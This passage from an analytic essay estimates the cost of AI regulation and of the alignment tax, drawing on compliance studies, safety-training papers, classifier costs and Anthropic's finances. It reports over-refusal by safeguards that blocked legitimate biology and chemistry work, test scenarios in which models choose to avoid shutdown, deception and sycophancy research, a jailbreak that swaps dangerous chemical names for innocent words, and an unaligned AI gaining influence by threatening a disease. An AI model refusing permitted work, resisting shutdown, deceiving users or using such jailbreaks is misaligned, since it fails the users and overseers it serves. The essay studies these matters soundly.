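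The estimates cover only costs that vary with the amount of data a firm uses, not fixed costs such as appointing a data protection officer. Demirer and colleagues cite surveys that put the cost of complying at $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for large ones. They also cite studies in which GDPR reduced investment in technology start-ups and led developers to withdraw apps. Their own study excludes multinationals, but they expect the effect on those firms to be smaller than average, since it was smaller for large firms.

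### Estimates for AI laws

When the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, it estimated compliance costs for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. For an average system worth about €170,000, complying would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verifying compliance could cost another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of between 5% and 9% of the system's value. The cost could be a much smaller share of the developer's total revenue. The Commission wanted the law to pass, so it had an interest in a low estimate. The estimate also excludes what frontier developers pay to comply with the rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, because legislators added those rules later.

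California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply directly to frontier developers and require the largest ones to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what either law costs these companies. SB 53 reserves its strictest requirements for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. If a developer of that size had to hire ten people at $300,000 each, it would spend 0.6% of its revenue on them, and a larger developer would spend a smaller share.

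The closest official estimate is for a rule that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed under President Biden. It would have required companies with very large models or computing clusters to report to the government every quarter. The bureau expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each if all 15 were affected. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, notes that industry groups called the estimate far too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. The higher figure is 0.16% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue.

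### Asking language models for an estimate

Rinehart wrote the analysis for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors lighter regulation. The analysis compares official estimates for the federal rule and two California privacy rules with estimates from three language models. One of the California rules requires businesses to assess the risks of some uses of personal data. The other lets consumers opt out of automated decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. Both rules apply mainly to businesses that use AI rather than those that develop frontier models.

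California commissioned its official estimates from economists at a consultancy and a state university, who consulted people in the industry. They expected the risk assessment to take 120 hours of staff time in the first year, at an average of $56.40 an hour, or $6,768 per business. The opt-out rule would take up to 360 hours of programmers' time, or $32,810. A business with $25 million in revenue would therefore spend up to 0.16% of its revenue on the two together in the first year, and less after that.

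Rinehart told ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours.

| Hours per business in the first year | Official | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| California risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| California opt-out rule | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Federal reporting rule | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |

Rinehart concludes that the official estimates may be systematically too low. But ChatGPT's ranges overlap the official figures for both California rules, and its estimate for the federal rule is lower than the official one. The evidence for Rinehart's conclusion is stronger after the first year, when California expected risk assessments to take 18 to 36 hours a year, while the models' estimates ranged from 40 to 240.

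The models had no records of what firms actually spent, and they may make the same errors because they were trained on similar text. Official paperwork estimates can also be too low or too high. Rinehart cites a 2018 government review of 200 such estimates, which found that one was too low by as much as $270 million and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

The cost also depends heavily on the hourly rate. Small businesses may have to hire outsiders, and Rinehart found market rates of $148 an hour for cybersecurity consultants and $395 for some software engineers. At those rates, the models' highest estimates for the two California rules come to about $374,000 in the first year, or 1.5% of revenue for the business with $25 million in revenue.

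Rinehart's statewide totals are less reliable. The official cost estimate for risk assessments is $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million a year after that, or less than $0.8 billion over ten years. Rinehart reports $4 billion to $7 billion, and the ten-year totals for the opt-out rule are also about ten times too high.

### The White House accord

In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord on AI safety with the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies set deadlines in December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

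| What each company agreed to do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to check that its models are safe | December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members review its compliance | January 2027 |

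The controls are partly meant to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

Neither the White House nor the companies appear to have published an estimate of what the accord will cost. Its commitments don't specify how many people a safety team needs or how thorough an audit must be, so one company could keep its promise with five staff and another with fifty. Some of the six companies already had safety teams and worked with outside evaluators, so only their additional work is a cost of the accord.

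None of the five commitments requires a company to wait for the auditor before releasing a model, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. If an audit did hold up the release of a finished model, the largest cost could come from the delay, as with reactors.

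## What aligning an AI model costs

An AI developer's spending on the safety teams and auditors in the White House accord would go mostly to staff time, as with other compliance work. Changing the model itself so that it behaves as its developer intends may also make it worse at some tasks, increase the computing it needs to run, or delay its release to customers.

Christiano's *Current work in AI alignment* (2020) describes two ways to deal with the alignment tax, the extra cost of an aligned AI system. One is to get developers to pay it, by persuading them individually or helping them coordinate so that they all do. The other is to reduce it, by advancing the kinds of AI that are easier to align or finding ways to align the kinds that developers already use. Foundries did something similar when they used cleaner resins to comply with OSHA's formaldehyde rule.

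### Performance, development and time

Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, divides the cost of aligning a model into three kinds. A performance tax is the aligned model's loss of ability compared with an unaligned one. A development tax is what the developer spends on alignment, such as researchers' time, computing power, and pay for people who rate the model's answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text, into one aligned enough to release.

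OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 to follow instructions and named the result InstructGPT. Leike, who led safety work at OpenAI at the time, made a "pretty rough" guess that developing InstructGPT cost about 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. Aligning GPT-3 took about nine months, but by 2022 OpenAI could produce a fairly good aligned model within three months because it could reuse data and code.

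These figures are old and a poor guide to alignment's share of a model's cost today. Leike thought that most of the development cost did not depend on the model's size, so the same alignment work would be a smaller share of a larger model's cost. But a more expensive model also justifies a larger alignment team.

### Converting lost performance into computing

A drop in a test score is hard to compare with a cost in money. Leike therefore suggests measuring how much extra computing the aligned model needs per use to match the unaligned one's performance. If it needs T% more, the tax is T%. One way to use the extra computing is to have the model attempt a task several times and keep the best answer.

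Suppose the aligned model makes n attempts at a fraction f of its tasks and one attempt at the rest, while the unaligned model makes one attempt at everything. Then

tax = f × (n − 1)

If the model always makes two attempts, f is 1 and n is 2, so the tax is 100%. In Leike's other example, the model makes four attempts at a tenth of its tasks. The unaligned model would have made one attempt at each of those tasks, so the aligned model uses 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 times as much computing in total, and the tax is 30%. Leike multiplies 4 by 10% and gets 40%, which is the gross amount of computing for the difficult tasks, like the $2.4 million gross cost in the OECD's example of firms that already filed some of their reports.

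Neither example includes the cost of picking the best answer or of working out which tasks need more attempts. The conversion also works only if extra attempts can restore the lost performance, which they can't if the model refuses a legitimate question every time.

### When alignment makes a model more useful

Some alignment training improves a model, which makes the tax negative. Pretrained models are awkward to use because they continue a text instead of helping the user. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. The computing needed to run a model is roughly proportional to its parameters, so the InstructGPT model needed less than 1% as much. The first version of InstructGPT did lose some accuracy on standard tests of question answering and translation,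 but OpenAI recovered most of it by mixing some of the original training data into the alignment training.

That comparison does not count content restrictions, which may make a model refuse legitimate requests. Still, it supports the argument in *The case for a negative alignment tax* that alignment work can make AI systems more useful. Developers have a commercial reason to do this kind of work even if nobody requires it, so much of it isn't a compliance cost by the baseline test that economists apply to regulation. The more expensive part is likely to be additional work, such as training an already helpful model to refuse dangerous requests.

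Some definitions rule out a negative tax. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which proposes a safety training method, defines the tax as the fall in a model's reasoning performance, or zero if performance rises. In an average of taxes defined this way, gains would not offset losses.

### Safety training and test scores

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, can lose a lot of their general ability in safety training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment by Huang and colleagues, who further trained one such model on two sets of safety examples. The set that improved safety more also reduced the model's general abilities more.

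The damage may come partly from how developers obtain the examples. Another model or a person usually writes them, so the reasoning in them doesn't resemble that of the model being trained. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested this by rewriting the examples to match the model's own way of reasoning. Compared with ordinary training on the original examples, average reasoning accuracy improved by 30.2% for one dataset and 21.2% for another, and the models stayed about as safe. The improvement is so large that ordinary training must have done serious damage, much of it avoidable.

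Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, tried to avoid the damage by changing the training itself. Training adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps. Some safety steps also change parameters that the model's other abilities depend on. The researchers used a few hundred examples of general tasks to estimate which directions of change affect those abilities, and removed that part from each safety step:

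g′ = g − U(Uᵀg)

Here g is the original step, and the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that affect general abilities. For example, if a model has two parameters and its general abilities depend only on the first, a safety step of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). The model still learns from the safety examples, but only in ways that should not affect its general abilities.

The researchers tested this on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. The table shows scores out of 100 before safety training, after two rounds of ordinary safety training, and after the same training with the corrected steps. The last row averages the six tests they count as general capability, four of which appear above it.

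| Test | Qwen: before | Ordinary | Corrected | Llama: before | Ordinary | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests (StrongReject) | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 34.2 | 31.0 | 31.3 | 22.9 | 26.9 | 28.0 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
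| Coping with misleading wording (AdvGLUE) | 77.6 | 66.9 | 72.4 | 46.3 | 34.5 | 43.7 |
| Average of six general tests | 56.9 | 51.8 | 55.0 | 49.3 | 43.1 | 47.9 |

Ordinary safety training lowered Qwen's average score by 5.1 points and Llama's by 6.3. The correction reduced these losses to 1.9 and 1.4 points. The losses varied widely by ability. General knowledge scores barely changed, while Llama's score for following instructions fell by 24 points. A customer's loss would therefore depend heavily on what they used the model for.

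Llama's smaller loss may come partly from weaker safety training, since the model also refused fewer harmful requests with the correction than without it. Qwen didn't refuse fewer, at least on the test in the table. Both models had some alignment training before the experiment, so the figures measure the loss from an additional round, not from alignment as a whole.

The correction adds to development costs by lengthening training, in one comparison from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. Training with the older remedy, which mixes in general data, took 4 hours 5 minutes. A few hours of training cost very little for models of this size.

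### Teaching good behavior during pretraining

Developers usually align a model after pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether starting earlier helps. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). For some models, they added about 1% more text, written by other AI systems, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well.

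They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two options, one of which was misaligned but tempting, such as avoiding a shutdown. The pretrained model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time without the added text and 9% of the time with it. On topics the researchers had not written any text about, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. The benefit lasted through later training. When the researchers instructed the finished models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34% without the added text and 9% with it.

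Adding the text throughout pretraining reduced the finished model's average score on seven capability tests from 49% to 45%. Most of the loss was on two tests of simple science and everyday physical reasoning. Adding it only near the end reduced the average to 47%. Tice and colleagues call this a minimal safety tax. They didn't have the resources to repeat the pretraining and measure how much scores vary by chance, so some of the difference may be noise.

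The computing cost was small. The cheapest version trained an existing model on another billion tokens, half of them from the new text, which added about 0.2% to the tokens it had already trained on. This worked nearly as well as adding the text throughout training. After later training, the misalignment rate was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when the text was added throughout.

The models were far behind the best ones of 2026, and choosing between two options is much easier than behaving well through a long task. Neither Tice and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues measured how much extra computing would restore the lost scores, so their results can't be converted into a percentage of cost, and a 4-point drop on a test isn't equivalent to a compliance cost of 4% of revenue.

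### The falling cost of safety classifiers

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block the harmful ones. Classifiers use extra computing every time someone uses the model, so their running cost is already in the form Leike suggests.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports tests of the first version of the company's classifiers on 10,000 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The classifiers reduced the jailbreaks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to the cost of computing. They also raised the refusal rate in 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. An earlier prototype refused so many harmless requests, and used so much computing, that it might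 not have been practical.

Attackers then found ways around the first version, such as telling the model to replace the names of dangerous chemicals with innocent words. An answer written this way looks harmless to a classifier that can't see the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched to a classifier that reads both sides of the conversation, which was harder to fool but cost about 50% more to run.

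To reduce the cost, they added a cheaper classifier that checks every conversation first and passes only the suspicious ones, about 10%, to the main classifier. It costs about a third as much to run as the main one, so using both costs about 43% (1/3 + 0.1) as much as running the main one on everything. They also rebuilt the main classifier on a newer model and made it more efficient. Finally, they replaced the first classifier with a probe, which costs almost nothing because it is a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces while it writes.

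| System | Extra computing | Rate of refusals or flags |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 23.7% | 0.38% |
| Classifier that reads both sides | About 36% | – |
| Cheaper classifier checks first | About 7% | – |
| Probe checks first | About 1% | 0.05% |

The two middle figures for computing are rough calculations from the ratios that Cunningham and colleagues report. The 1% comes from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* and applies to Claude Opus 4, a large model. The same classifiers would add a larger percentage to the cost of a smaller model. The 0.05% comes from a trial in which the classifiers ran on real conversations without blocking any.

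The final system was also the hardest to break. In 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found a single method that got detailed answers to all of the test's dangerous questions. Over about a year, the computing cost of this safeguard fell by more than 95% while the protection improved. A cost estimate based on the first version would have been far too high, as happened with OSHA's cotton dust and vinyl chloride rules.

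### Who gets the wrongful refusals

Even when the average refusal rate is low, a few users may be refused often. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the first version, reports that the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, which are much harder. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes.

The problem became more visible with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026. When its safeguards detected a sensitive request, they could pass it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that it happened on about 8% of its tasks. Another tester, Vals AI, scored Fable 5 first with the weaker model's answers included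 and then with every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered the overall score only from 75.1% to 74.9%, but it lowered the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.2% to 55.6%.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, because waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In Leike's terms, it accepted a higher performance tax to avoid a time-to-deployment tax. In August, an update cut the number of biology requests that went to a weaker model by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biologists. The safeguards on the later Fable 5.1 blocked fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's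 had at launch, according to Anthropic, but were still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5.

A model can wrongly refuse more harmless requests without being clearly safer. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports how often models refused to screen biological sequences for danger. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 38% of the harmless sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 7%. For toxins, their refusal rates were 83% and 76%, a difference too small to be clear given the margins of error.

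### A mathematical definition

Researchers usually measure the tax after training, by comparing test scores. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, tries to define it in a way that would let developers predict it. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and researchers have found that some concepts correspond to directions in the space of these lists. Young assumes that safety has such a direction, v, and that each capability has one too, c. Both have length 1, and α is the angle between them. The tax rate for that capability is

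τ = (v · c)² = cos² α

If the directions are perpendicular, τ is 0, and the developer can make the model safer without affecting the capability. Otherwise, some of the change that would make the model safer also affects the capability. Suppose training can move the model's internal numbers by at most a distance B. The largest safety gain that leaves the capability unchanged is

B × √(1 − τ)

At an angle of 60 degrees, τ is 0.25 and the developer can get 87% of the safety gain that would otherwise be possible.

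The definition is flawed because squaring removes the sign. The rate τ is 1 when safety and a capability lie in the same direction, so that training that improves one also improves the other, and it is also 1 when they lie in opposite directions, so that improving one damages the other. Young writes that a rate of 1 means any safety gain requires a loss of capability, but by the paper's own equations this is true only when the directions are opposite. The rate therefore measures how closely safety and a capability are linked, and it can be high even when the tax is negative.

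The theory makes two main predictions. Developers should be able to tell which abilities safety training will affect by measuring these directions before they start. And part of the tax should shrink in larger models. Some unrelated concepts overlap only because the model has to fit so many of them into a limited number of dimensions. In Young's simplest version, the total rate across capabilities is

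τ = τ₀ + m/d

where m is the number of capabilities that overlap with safety by accident, and d is the number of dimensions. With 40 such capabilities, the accidental part is 1% in a model with 4,000 dimensions and 0.5% in one with 8,000. It doesn't shrink if the number of capabilities grows as fast as the number of dimensions.

The other part, τ₀, doesn't depend on the model's size, because the overlap comes from the tasks themselves. Young's example is persuasive writing, which may draw on the same skills as manipulation. Similarly, someone who knows a lot of chemistry knows more about making dangerous compounds.

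Young proposes testing the theory by tracking the tax on each ability across models of different sizes, but doesn't report doing so. Earlier findings fit the theory, but Young doesn't count them as evidence because other theories would fit them too. The theory covers only average behavior and small changes to a model, so it may underestimate the tax for making a model safe against determined attackers. It also assumes that the developer already knows which direction is safe.

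### Models that people cannot evaluate

All measurements so far come from today's methods and from behavior that people can check. When a good test exists, alignment can take very little compute. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten problems, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. The agents worked with small models, and each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

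The agents found methods that reduced all ten problems, and the best ones also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, so running them cost at most about $960 per problem, excluding the computing for training and testing. The researchers rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's scores on three capability tests. That check could not detect a loss too small to distinguish from chance, so these methods may still have a small performance tax.

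Chen and colleagues contrast these problems with ones where no reliable test exists and people have to judge the results. Leike expected today's alignment techniques to stop working once models do tasks that people struggle to evaluate. Developers would then need AI systems to help them judge the answers, and in 2022 they were still building the tools for this. If nobody can tell a good answer from one that only looks good, developers can't reliably train the model to give good answers or measure how much performance the model has lost.

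Researchers study a simplified version of this problem by having a weak model teach a stronger one. They measure success as

(student's score − teacher's score) / (student's full potential − teacher's score)

A score of 0.8 would mean that the student falls short of its full potential by a fifth of the gap, which is a kind of performance tax. The Decoder reports that nine AI agents beat a team of human researchers at improving this score, but that the gains vanished when Anthropic tried to use them in production. Researchers can calculate the score because they know the right answers, which they would not have for a task that nobody can evaluate.

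The cost of aligning such systems is therefore unknown. It could be too small to notice, or an aligned system could need a hundred times as much computing as an unaligned one. It may also be that no method works, however much developers spend.

Leike argues that even a very high performance tax might be affordable for AI systems that do alignment research, because they don't have to compete for customers. If the research needed for each new model would cost 1% of the model's development budget using unaligned systems, a 1,000% tax would raise that to 11%. Delay would be a bigger problem, because if alignment research fell behind, developers would have to slow down or pause work on more capable models, which Leike thinks would be very difficult to coordinate.

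## What a few percent would mean for an AI developer

Nobody knows what it will cost to align future AI models, but Anthropic's accounts show what a tax of a given size would mean for a developer today. The company published them in autumn 2026, when it offered shares to the public. A tax of a few percent would be a small part of Anthropic's spending. Its effect on competition depends on whether it is a one-time loss, slows the developer's progress every year, or delays its models.

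### Anthropic's third quarter

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16,956 million and an operating loss of $567 million, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Its biggest expense was compute, the computers that train and run its models. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, puts compute and infrastructure at $9.9 billion, or 58% of revenue, and staff at $1.7 billion. So for Anthropic,

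share of revenue = 0.58 × share of compute spending

American factories spent an average of 0.62% of their sales on running pollution controls in 1991. The same share of Anthropic's revenue is $105 million a quarter, or about 1% of its compute spending. A 10% rise in its total compute costs would add $990 million a quarter, or about 6% of revenue.

These costs can't be expressed as a share of profit for a company that made a loss. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports an adjusted operating profit of about $2.5 billion, a margin of 15%, which excludes pay in shares and $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. The last column of the table uses this figure, which overstates profit because pay in shares is a real cost to the company's owners.

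| Cost per quarter | Amount | Share of revenue | Share of compute | Share of adjusted profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average US factory's share, 1991 | $105 million | 0.62% | 1.1% | 4% |
| OSHA's revenue threshold | $170 million | 1.0% | 1.7% | 7% |
| Anthropic's price cuts and discounts | $600 million | 3.5% | 6.1% | 24% |
| A 10% rise in compute costs | $990 million | 5.8% | 10% | 39% |

The third row is revenue that, according to Nolan, Anthropic gave up between the second and third quarters by releasing new models at lower prices and giving some customers discounts. Compute spending also rose from 48% to 58% of revenue over that period, partly because the company rented $5 billion of compute at short notice, which costs much more than renting it years ahead. That 10-point increase was about 16 times the factory average, and revenue still grew by 47%. A tax of 1% or 2% of revenue would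 be hard to notice among changes of this size.

The price of compute may understate the cost when computers are scarce. If Anthropic couldn't get more and each answer took 10% more computing, it would have about 9% fewer answers to sell. At unchanged prices, it would lose about 9% of its revenue instead of 6%, unless it took computers away from research.

### What the accounts leave out

The headline figures don't separate safety spending from the rest of the compute and payroll, or the compute that served customers from the compute used for research. The second gap matters because some safeguards add only to the cost of serving customers. If half the compute served customers, the first version of Anthropic's classifiers, which added 23.7% to that compute, would have cost 6.9% of revenue. The latest version, which adds about 1%, would have cost 0.3%.

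Anthropic has published one figure on safety. It estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute in the week of July 13–20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If that week was typical and research took half of all compute, safety work used about $300 million of compute in the quarter, or 1.8% of revenue. Even if research took all the compute, safety work's compute would have been 3.5% of revenue. These figures leave out the safety researchers' pay.

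These figures also include work that Anthropic would have done anyway to make its models useful, so they don't measure the alignment tax. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds that the company would expect such figures to change if developers agreed to slow down together.

### Copying an unaligned AI's strategy

A developer's owners care about profit, but many people who study alignment taxes worry more about who will have influence over the future once AI systems do most of the work. Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, which he set out in 2019, is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain lasting influence, a group of people with similar resources and aligned AI could use a similar strategy and gain about as much. The name comes from game theory, where some proofs work by letting one player copy the other's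 winning strategy.

If the assumption holds, people who start with 90% of the world's resources should keep about 90% of the influence. When an unaligned AI makes money by building data centers, an aligned AI can do the same, and people can decide later what to do with the proceeds.

A large alignment tax would prevent this. If aligned AI needs twice as much computing for the same work, its owners will get only half as much work from each computer, even if they copy everything an unaligned AI does. The assumption can also fail without a tax, for example if an unaligned AI gains influence by threatening to release a disease. People won't want to make the same threat, and they are more vulnerable to disease than software is.

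### Cost, performance and date

How large a tax must be to matter depends on the kind of competition the developer faces. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, calls an AI system cost-competitive if it costs no more to build and run than its rivals, performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well, and date-competitive if its developer can finish it as soon or not much later. These roughly match Leike's development, performance and time-to-deployment taxes, except that Kokotajlo's categories count extra computing for each answer as a cost.

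In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a single system starts to improve so quickly that whoever controls it gains a decisive advantage. A project that builds a system twice as capable at half the price would still lose if it finished 100 days later. In another scenario, AI systems take over the economy over several decades, and nobody dominates. The date a system is finished then hardly matters, and the systems with the best combination of cost and performance spread.

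Kokotajlo gives a reason to think that a tax of a few percent could do harm even in the gradual scenario. Given enough time, developers will try many designs, and small differences in cost and performance will matter more than luck. Some unaligned systems will also act unethically where aligned ones won't. He thinks the gains from this are plausibly small, in which case they would decide the outcome only if competition were extremely intense. But a race decided entirely by timing leaves too little time for alignment. He therefore suggests that the best hope may be a moderate race, long enough for developers to align their systems but too short for small cost advantages to decide who wins.

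### A one-time loss, slower growth and a delay

Suppose two developers are level, and one of them begins to pay an alignment tax. If the tax puts it a time L behind, and output doubles every T, then its output falls short of its rival's by

gap = 1 − 2^(−L/T)

The table applies this to three kinds of tax. The first reduces output by 5% once, after which both developers grow equally fast. The second slows growth by 5%, so in five years the developer makes 4.75 years' progress and ends up three months behind. The third is a single delay of 60 or 90 days.

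The columns show three growth rates. The first, 3% a year, is typical for an economy. The last comes from *When AI Builds Itself* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's analysis, in which the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months. In that column, "output" means task length.

| Gap between the taxed developer and its rival | Growth of 3% a year | Doubling every year | Doubling every four months |
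|---|---|---|---|
| One-time loss of 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Growth 5% slower, after five years | 0.7% | 16% | 41% |
| Delay of 60 days | 0.5% | 11% | 29% |
| Delay of 90 days | 0.7% | 16% | 40% |

In an economy that grows by 3% a year, the one-time loss is by far the worst of the three, and it takes about 21 months of growth to make up. A developer can make up the same loss in nine days if the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, but a 90-day delay then leaves its models handling tasks only 60% as long as those its rival's models can handle. Most of the evidence from older industries is about costs like the one in the first row, though delays to nuclear plants were an exception.

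The same arithmetic shows when the strategy-stealing assumption would fail. If people with aligned AI start with 90% of all resources and lose 5% of their output once, their share falls to 89.5% and stays there. If instead their output grows 5% more slowly than everyone else's, which doubles every four months, their share falls to 84% after five years and to 53% after twenty. Output could not keep doubling that quickly for twenty years, but with slower growth their share would still fall, only more gradually.

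Slower growth could come from moving researchers or computers to safety work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Here labor includes work done by AI systems. By this formula, a developer that diverted 6% of its research compute from making models more capable would slow its software progress by 2.7%. Diverting 6% of the researchers' time as well would slow it by 6%. Anthropic's reported share of compute for safety could therefore reduce growth by about as much as the loss in the table. These percentages depend on the exact equation, though Tadepalli notes that his main conclusion doesn't. They also assume that safety work doesn't improve a model's capabilities, which earlier examples such as InstructGPT contradict.

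A lag may also shrink because a developer that is behind can copy published methods and learn from its rivals' products. It may instead grow if better models speed up the leader's research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a bet on the second possibility. He summarizes Anthropic's core business plan as having AI build better AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

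### The wait that Amodei proposed

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a law that would deliberately delay AI developers. One of the five principles for legislation in his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) is a speed limit to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build ever better AI systems without people in control. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one.

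This wait would not delay sales, so it should cost less than the release delays in the table. The developer's researchers could also keep using their older model. Suppose the new one would make research 1.5 times as fast. In a 60-day wait, the researchers would do work that would have taken 40 days with the new model, so they would lose 20 days. In a 90-day wait, they would lose 30. If task length doubles every four months, the developer would end up 11% to 16% behind a rival that didn't wait. If it waited like this for two new models a year, it would lose 40 to 60 days of progress, two to three times the slowdown in the table's second row.

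Holding back a finished model from customers would cost more, because an AI model goes out of date while it waits, whereas a reactor that opens a year late is about as useful as it would have been. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, puts the half-life of a benchmark lead at six to twelve months. By that estimate, a model held back for 60 to 90 days would lose between 11% and 29% of its lead before release.

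If the law covered every frontier developer, they would all wait, so none would fall behind. A developer outside the law's reach would gain on them, as foreign factories do when only domestic ones must pay for pollution controls. Amodei's plan therefore also includes coordinating with China and limiting its access to advanced chips.

Anthropic has begun to slow down without such a law. It adopted a 14-day wait, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). In the example above, that wait would delay progress by less than five days. Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, a delay that Amodei called "very substantial", according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026). If the company lost all six weeks, the gap would be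 21%. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up.

Parekh cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on this news. Investors evidently didn't think the delay would ruin the company. But the rise is weak evidence that the delay cost Anthropic little, because investors may have been reacting to the chance of a law that would slow everyone, or to something else that morning.

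### Customers

An AI developer's customers can switch to a rival without anyone building a new plant, unlike when a factory's production moves. The earlier condition for a worthwhile move still applies, but the one-off cost is now what a customer spends on testing another model and adapting its software.

Suppose a company pays $1 million a year for an AI model, as more than 1,900 of Anthropic's customers do, and a rival developer without an alignment tax charges 3% less. Switching would save the company $30,000 a year. If that saving lasted twenty years, switching would be worthwhile at any cost below about $340,000. But a developer's advantage may last only a year, and then switching would have to cost less than $30,000, which wouldn't pay for much engineering. A customer whose software already works with several models can switch for almost nothing, so even a 3% saving would be enough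 reason to switch, as it was for the clothing brands that choose between factories.

PitchBook thinks switching costs outlast any lead on benchmarks, because large customers build a model deep into their systems and come to depend on the developer's support. Rijo reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, which means existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Customers whose use grows this fast are unlikely to leave over a few percent. But the figure comes from a boom in which most developers' sales were rising, so it can't show how loyal customers would be to a model that had fallen behind.

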